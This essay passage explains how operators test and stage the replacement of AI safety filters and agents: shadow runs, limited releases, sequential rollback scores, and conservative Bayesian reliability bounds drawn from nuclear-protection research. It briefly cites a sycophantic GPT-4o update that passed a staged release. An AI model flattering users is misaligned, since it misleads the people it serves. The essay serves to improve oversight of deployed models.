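The proportion of bad messages in live traffic can change the decision to replace a filter. On Uber's benchmark, adding a list of blocked intents to the list of allowed ones cut the share of bad messages that the filter let through from 4.7 to 2.0 per cent. But the share of legitimate messages it blocked rose from 3.6 to 8.2 per cent, so neither version dominates the other. Overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point because almost half the benchmark's messages were ones the filter should block. If the same error rates held in live traffic where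 1 message in 100 is bad, the filter with both lists would stop about 3 more bad messages and block about 455 more legitimate ones for every 10,000 messages.

A disagreement between the filters doesn't show which one is wrong. Uber therefore uses a stronger language model to judge production examples without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where that model and the filter disagree, plus a sample where they agree.

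Shadow runs work well for filters, which make one decision at a time. They are less informative about agents, because the incumbent's action determines what happens next. If the incumbent deletes a file and the candidate would have kept it, the shadow run can't show what the candidate would have done later. It also can't show how people would react to the candidate, such as legitimate users complaining about its refusals or attackers looking for its weak points.

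The next stage is therefore limited enforcement, in which the candidate's decisions take effect for a small part of the traffic. Uber uses the same frozen copy of the filter's lists in the shadow run and the limited release, so nobody can introduce an untested change between them. If a regression appears, operators stop the release and keep or restore the previous copy. Uber reports that in production its filter wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent of legitimate messages and allows less than 2 per cent of the messages it should block. Those rates describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the staged release contributed.

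A limited release can expose regressions too rare for an offline test to catch. If the candidate handles 1 per cent of ten million daily requests, or 100,000, a regression that affects 1 request in 10,000 would occur about ten times a day, compared with about 1,000 times after a full release. Operators still have to recognise the regression when it happens. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small share of users first, and the measures it was watching looked good. A limited release also gives little protection against harms so severe that one occurrence is too many.

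### Looking at live data more than once

During a release, operators usually look at the results every day or every hour, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look scheduled in advance. If the two policies are equally safe and operators test for a difference at the 5 per cent level at ten evenly spaced times, the chance that at least one test is significant is about 19 per cent. Operators who stop at the first significant result will often roll back a good candidate or declare an improvement that isn't there.

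A sequential test lets operators check the results repeatedly during a limited release. For a filter, they can keep the incumbent running in shadow mode and have reviewers label each disagreement as a fix or a break. They start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 after every break and halve it after every fix. If fixes and breaks are equally likely, the score stays at 1 on average, because (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. A score that averages 1 and never falls below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Operators can therefore check the score after every case and roll back if it reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5 per cent however long they watch.

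For example, if the score has stayed below 20 through 12 breaks and 3 fixes, it is now 1.5¹² × 0.5³, or 16.2. One more break raises it to 24.3, so the operators restore the incumbent. Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s.

With these multipliers, the score tends to rise only when more than about 63 per cent of the changes are breaks. Multipliers closer to 1, such as 1.1 and 0.9, can detect a smaller excess of breaks but need more cases.

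Operators need a non-inferiority test before expanding the release, because a score that stays below 20 doesn't show that the candidate is no worse than the deployed policy. If they repeat the test and expand as soon as it passes once, a bad candidate has several chances to pass by luck. With five planned tests, running each at the 1 per cent level keeps the total risk of this at or below 5 per cent.

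### Inheriting the incumbent's record

An incumbent that has run for years has an operating record that a new candidate lacks. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much of that record can count as evidence for a successor if people believe it is better. One of their examples is a nuclear plant's protection system, which must shut down the reactor when a sensor detects danger. They measure reliability by the probability that the system fails on a random demand.

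Their method starts with two judgements that an assessor makes before testing the candidate:

- a limit p on the incumbent's failure probability, with a doubt α that the true value is higher, and
- a confidence c that the candidate's failure probability is no higher than the incumbent's.

"No worse" here refers to the overall failure rate, so the candidate may still regress on particular demands.

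A standard Bayesian analysis would require a full probability distribution over both systems' failure rates, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every distribution that fits the stated judgements and reports the worst result. Before any tests, the candidate's expected failure probability is at most

1 − (c − α)(1 − p),

provided that c is greater than α. Suppose the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the incumbent's failure probability is below 0.001, and 90 per cent sure that the candidate is no worse. There is then at least an 89 per cent chance that both beliefs are true, and in that case the worst failure probability the candidate could have is 0.001. In the other 11 per cent of cases it might fail every time. The total is 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11, or about 0.111.

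That is more than 100 times the incumbent's limit, but successful tests reduce it quickly. The table gives the worst-case expected failure probability when the candidate handles every test demand correctly.

| Failure-free test demands | c = 90% | c = 99% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |

Ten successes have a large effect because they rule out a candidate that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a candidate that fails on about 10 per cent of demands, which could still pass ten tests by luck. After 1,000 successes, the worst possibility is a failure rate of about 0.2 per cent, and the assessor's initial confidence matters much less. Even with c at 50 per cent, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.0013.

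However many tests the candidate passes, the bound on its failure probability can fall only to 0.001, the limit the assessor set for the incumbent. The assessor has said only that the incumbent's failure probability is probably no higher than this limit and that the candidate's is probably no higher than the incumbent's. Both statements would be true if each system had a failure probability of exactly 0.001.

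To get a smaller bound, the assessor needs a further belief about the incumbent. If the assessor also believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the incumbent contains no faults, and c is 90 per cent, the bound falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 failure-free demands and 0.000037 after 10,000. That belief might be reasonable for a small, simple protection system, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

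Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the full distribution of beliefs about the incumbent as a starting point for the candidate, even if the assessor is certain that the candidate is no worse. This method becomes optimistic once the candidate starts passing tests, though it seems cautious. In one of their examples, both systems start with an expected failure probability of 999 in a million. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the method gives about 9 in a million, while the worst case is about 26 in a million.

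The worst case is higher because the candidate may have improved on a bad incumbent just enough to pass the tests, a possibility the shortcut ignores. If the incumbent failed on 1 per cent of demands, an equally bad candidate would almost certainly have failed during testing. A candidate that failed on 30 demands in a million would have had about a 5 per cent chance of handling 100,000 without a failure.

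The hardest input to justify is c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified it, and they chose the values in their examples arbitrarily. They suggest a few sources of evidence. For a bug fix, c could come from records of how often such fixes help. If the new system is the old one with extra safety checks, c could be high, but still below 100 per cent because the checks might introduce a new fault. A dominance check could also support a value for c, but then its test cases can't also count as failure-free demands.

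The calculation also assumes that test results are independent, which is doubtful if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that without this assumption, a long run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if that confidence was too low to begin with. In some scenarios, a few failures would have given the assessor more confidence than none. A run without failures might mean that each success makes the next one more likely, in which case the tests provide less information than the same number of independent tests would.

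A bound is also conservative only for the claim it was built for. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that different claims have different worst cases. The beliefs that give the highest expected failure rate may not give the lowest chance that a system will survive its next 1,000 demands, so an assessor who wants that chance has to do a new calculation.

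Finally, the candidate has to face the same demands as the incumbent did. This is plausible for a protection system in the same power plant but much less so for a chatbot, because people may use a new version for new tasks and attackers will look for its own weaknesses. A chatbot's long record of resisting attacks therefore supports its successor much less than a comparable record would in a reactor.
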